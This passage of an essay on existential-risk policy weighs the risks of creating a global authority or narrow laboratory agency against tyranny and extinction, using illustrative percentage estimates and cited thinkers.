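People know even less about what an authority would do. Ord once guessed that eliminating great-power war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. An authority with inspectors should do more than prevent war, but Ord's guess still makes 60 per cent look optimistic. If the authority removed only a tenth of a one in six risk, it would lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, less than the 2 points that creating it would add.

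One reader of Armstrong's post doubted that a world government would remove much risk. The reader argued that wars between states might become civil wars, and that national governments already mishandle predictable storms and earthquakes. Armstrong replied that many countries look after their own forests quite well, while overfishing has devastated the seas they share. Another reader objected that a government can make one company responsible for each plot of forest, but cannot divide up moving fish that way. Fishing may be harder to manage even under a single government, so the contrast between forests and seas is only weak evidence for a global government.

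The risk of creating a global authority depends mostly on whether powerful states consent. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be dangerous where its opponents are strong, but that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too. The 2 per cent figure would probably be far too low for an attempt to disarm China or the United States against its will.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* roughly estimates the risk of permanent tyranny at 0.3 per cent. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of success is low partly because other countries would resist. If a ruler who captured a global authority had a 50 per cent chance of success, the estimate would rise to about 3 per cent.

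Caplan is much more worried. He puts the chance of lasting world totalitarianism over a thousand years at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. If the tyranny risk in the test were also 25 per cent, and a tyranny would destroy everything, the authority would be worth creating only if the baseline was above 45 per cent.

### Why the estimates cannot settle the matter

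The invented totals of 11 and 10 are so close that a small error in any figure could reverse the result, and the real errors could be large. Suppose the baseline stays at 10 per cent, the authority removes between 30 and 90 per cent of it, the creation risk is between 1 and 4 per cent, and the tyranny risk is between 2.5 and 10 per cent. If a tyranny would destroy everything, the total with the authority could be anywhere from 4.5 to 21 points.

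More research could narrow some of these ranges, but there is no long record of world governments or human extinctions to check the estimates against. Armstrong suggests dividing the problem into smaller parts and testing a model of each part against history, for example by studying why some democracies became tyrannies. He warns that researchers can still choose parts that give the answer they want.

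The figures also depend on one another. An authority with more soldiers and better surveillance might remove more of the baseline risk, but it would also be more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Restraints on the authority might reduce the tyranny risk but let more defectors escape. Combining the effectiveness of the strongest authority imaginable with the tyranny risk of a much weaker one would therefore be a mistake.

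### Is tyranny easier to undo than extinction?

Extinction is permanent, but people might eventually escape a tyranny, and the test's severity figure accounts for this. If only a quarter of the tyrannies that initially looked permanent really were, and the others ended early enough to do little harm to the long-term future, the average severity would be about a quarter. The total with the authority would then be 7.25 points, which is below 10.

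Armstrong gives some tentative reasons for optimism. In his informal reading of history, dictatorships are not very stable, and regimes seldom get much worse after their first few generations of leaders. Regimes seem most likely to get worse just after a violent transition, so an authority that states created peacefully might be both less dangerous to create and less likely to become tyrannical.

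He admits that a world government would be unusual because it would have no outside rivals. Researchers could study isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but he can't think of a large, modern democracy that was isolated. The Japanese example is not very reassuring. The shoguns kept the country largely closed for more than two centuries, and the arrival of American warships in 1853 helped bring them down, but a world tyranny would face no such outside pressure.

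Even a tyranny that eventually ends can do permanent damage. It might start a nuclear war as it collapses, or wipe out a people and their language. The possibility of recovering from tyranny is a good reason to count it as less bad than extinction on average, but not to assume that all its harms would be temporary.

### Does waiting keep options open?

Separate states could create an authority later, but an authority might be impossible to abolish, which seems to favour waiting. Suppose the 10 per cent baseline is spread evenly over the century, and ten years of research into safer institutions would reduce the tyranny risk from 5 per cent to 3. The world would face 1 point of risk in the decade of waiting and 3.6 over the next nine decades, with the authority at work. Adding 2 points for the risk of creating the authority and 3 for tyranny gives a total of 9.6. In the worst case, waiting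 would therefore be better than creating the authority now (11) or never creating it (10).

This assumes that the choice would still be available in ten years, which MacAskill and Hadshar give reason to doubt. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), they argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become a world government by default. If a private company got there first, they expect that its government would take over the project hastily and without involving other countries. So if people refused to design a global authority in advance, someone else might still create one and design it badly.

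Bostrom suggests that a singleton created beforehand might also share the benefits of new technology more fairly than one created by whoever won the race. If there were a 10 per cent chance that somebody would seize control of the world during the ten-year wait, and half of these takeovers would lead to lasting tyranny, waiting would add another 5 percentage points of risk. Someone who expects no such takeover for a century has much less reason to hurry. But people who disagree about when to act could still agree to start designing an authority, because designing one does not commit anyone to creating it.

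### Are rival states already a form of lock-in?

Some people argue that the world is already locked into the competition between states that Assadi describes. States compete for security, and one that gives up its weapons risks conquest. No powerful state will hand its power to an international body, so the competition continues and keeps producing more dangerous weapons. On this view, rejecting a global authority would not keep the future open, because the competition already determines it.

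States have changed a great deal, even though the competition between them has been hard to end. Most of the old empires have broken up, and France and Germany no longer prepare to fight each other. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and nobody has conquered it, though it could count on help from other American countries. Also, if the system of rival states were impossible to change, nobody could create the authority that is supposed to replace it.

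Still, the argument points to an outcome that the test leaves out, a future that avoids catastrophe but is disappointing. If endless competition removed a tenth of the value of every future that avoided catastrophe, the loss from doing without an authority would be 19 points instead of 10. An authority that never became a tyranny might also cause stagnation. If that removed a tenth of the future's value, the authority's worst-case total would rise from 11 points to about 20. Armstrong leaves such losses out of his comparison because he doesn't think inefficiency is a large problem and expects a democratic singleton to be only a transitional stage.

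### Could tyranny be worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours thinks stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, because billions of people might live in terror with very little hope of escape. If it were worse, the severity figure in the test would be more than 100 per cent. If tyranny were twice as bad as extinction, the authority would come out worse, by 16 points to 10. Even with the baseline doubled, the two options would tie at 20.

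Most historical tyrannies do not seem to have been this bad for most of their subjects, who usually preferred living under them to dying. A tyranny that lasted for millennia could be crueller, and 80,000 Hours also worries that it might exploit AI systems capable of suffering. Suppose nine in ten lasting tyrannies would destroy half of the future's value, but the tenth would be five times as bad as extinction. On average, they would be 95 per cent as bad as extinction, and having the authority would be slightly worse than doing without one, at 10.75 points to 10. The worst tenth would account for more than half of the expected harm from tyranny.

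People will disagree about these numbers even if they agree about the facts. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering may reject any authority that could cause it. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations is far worse than anything a ruler could do will be more willing to take the risk. But rejecting the authority would not remove the danger of a cruel tyranny, since a single state with powerful enough weapons might also create one.

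### The same test for a narrow authority

An agency that dealt only with dangerous laboratories would remove less risk than a world government, but it would probably also create less. If 3 of the 10 percentage points of baseline risk come from engineered diseases, which is close to Ord's estimate for pandemics, and the agency removes 60 per cent of that risk, it removes 1.8 points. States would not have to disarm to create the agency, so the risk from creating it might be 0.2 per cent. If it had no army and could not watch people at home, the risk of tyranny might be 0.5 per cent.

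| Total risk in points | No authority | Laboratory agency | World government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny destroys everything | 10 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Tyranny destroys half | 10 | 8.65 | 8.5 |
| Baseline doubled, tyranny destroys everything | 20 | 17.1 | 15 |

The agency does better than no authority in all three cases, although these figures are again invented. The world government does better than the agency only if tyranny is less severe or the baseline is higher. Once the agency exists, a world government is justified only if its additional powers remove more risk than they add. In the first case, they would remove another 4.2 points of risk but add 6.3.

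One of Armstrong's readers suggested a "non-sovereign singleton" that would deal only with existential risks and leave countries otherwise independent. The medieval Catholic Church was a partial precedent, because it collected a tenth of peasants' incomes across Europe while the kings fought one another. The reader wondered whether such an agency could stop dangerous research by countries at war. A government that fears defeat may be especially unwilling to let inspectors in, so the agency might be least effective during wars, when the need for it is greatest.

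*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how much countries would need to intervene in one another's affairs, for example through AI-enabled surveillance, to keep the world stable. If the laboratory agency had to watch every home to find one person making a disease, its risk of tyranny might rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Its worst-case total would then be 13.4 points, more than the world government's 11, because it would bring the same danger of tyranny while protecting against only one kind of catastrophe.
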